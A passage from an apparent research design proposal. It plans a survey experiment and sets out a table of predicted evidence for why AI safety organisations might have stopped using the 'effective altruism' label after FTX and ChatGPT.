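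The experiment would have to be large. Suppose half of the participants would agree to a meeting, and FTX reminders cut that by ten percentage points more for an EA group than for a group with no label. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 780 people in each of four groups, or roughly 3,100 in all. The 2024 survey that asked AI researchers for their biggest worry had 4,260 respondents, so recruiting enough AI researchers is feasible. Recruiting enough congressional staff would be much harder. The result would describe opinion today, not in 2023. If the reminder had no effect, people might not care about FTX, or they might already think of it whenever they see the words "effective altruism". Asking participants at the end what they knew about EA beforehand would help distinguish these explanations.

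The results that would favour each explanation are:

| Explanation | Archived pages | Dated documents | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandals | Removals jump after November 2022 in every cause, most of all among groups with FTX money | Staff first question the name after FTX falls, and mention it | The EA label puts people off, and the reminder makes it worse |
| ChatGPT and public concern | Removals are few and mostly in AI from spring 2023; many new groups never use the name | Staff write that EA no longer describes their members or audience | The label makes little difference |
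| Policy work | Policy groups avoid the name before 2022, or drop it when they take up a bill | Staff name the politicians or allies they want to win over | Any movement's label puts policy staff off, with or without the reminder |
| AI-only funding and groups | New groups without the name appear as new grants and courses open | Organisers discuss what funders and applicants want | The label makes little difference |
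| Academic interest | University groups never use the name, before or after 2022 | Staff do not discuss EA at all | Researchers judge the proposal and ignore the label |
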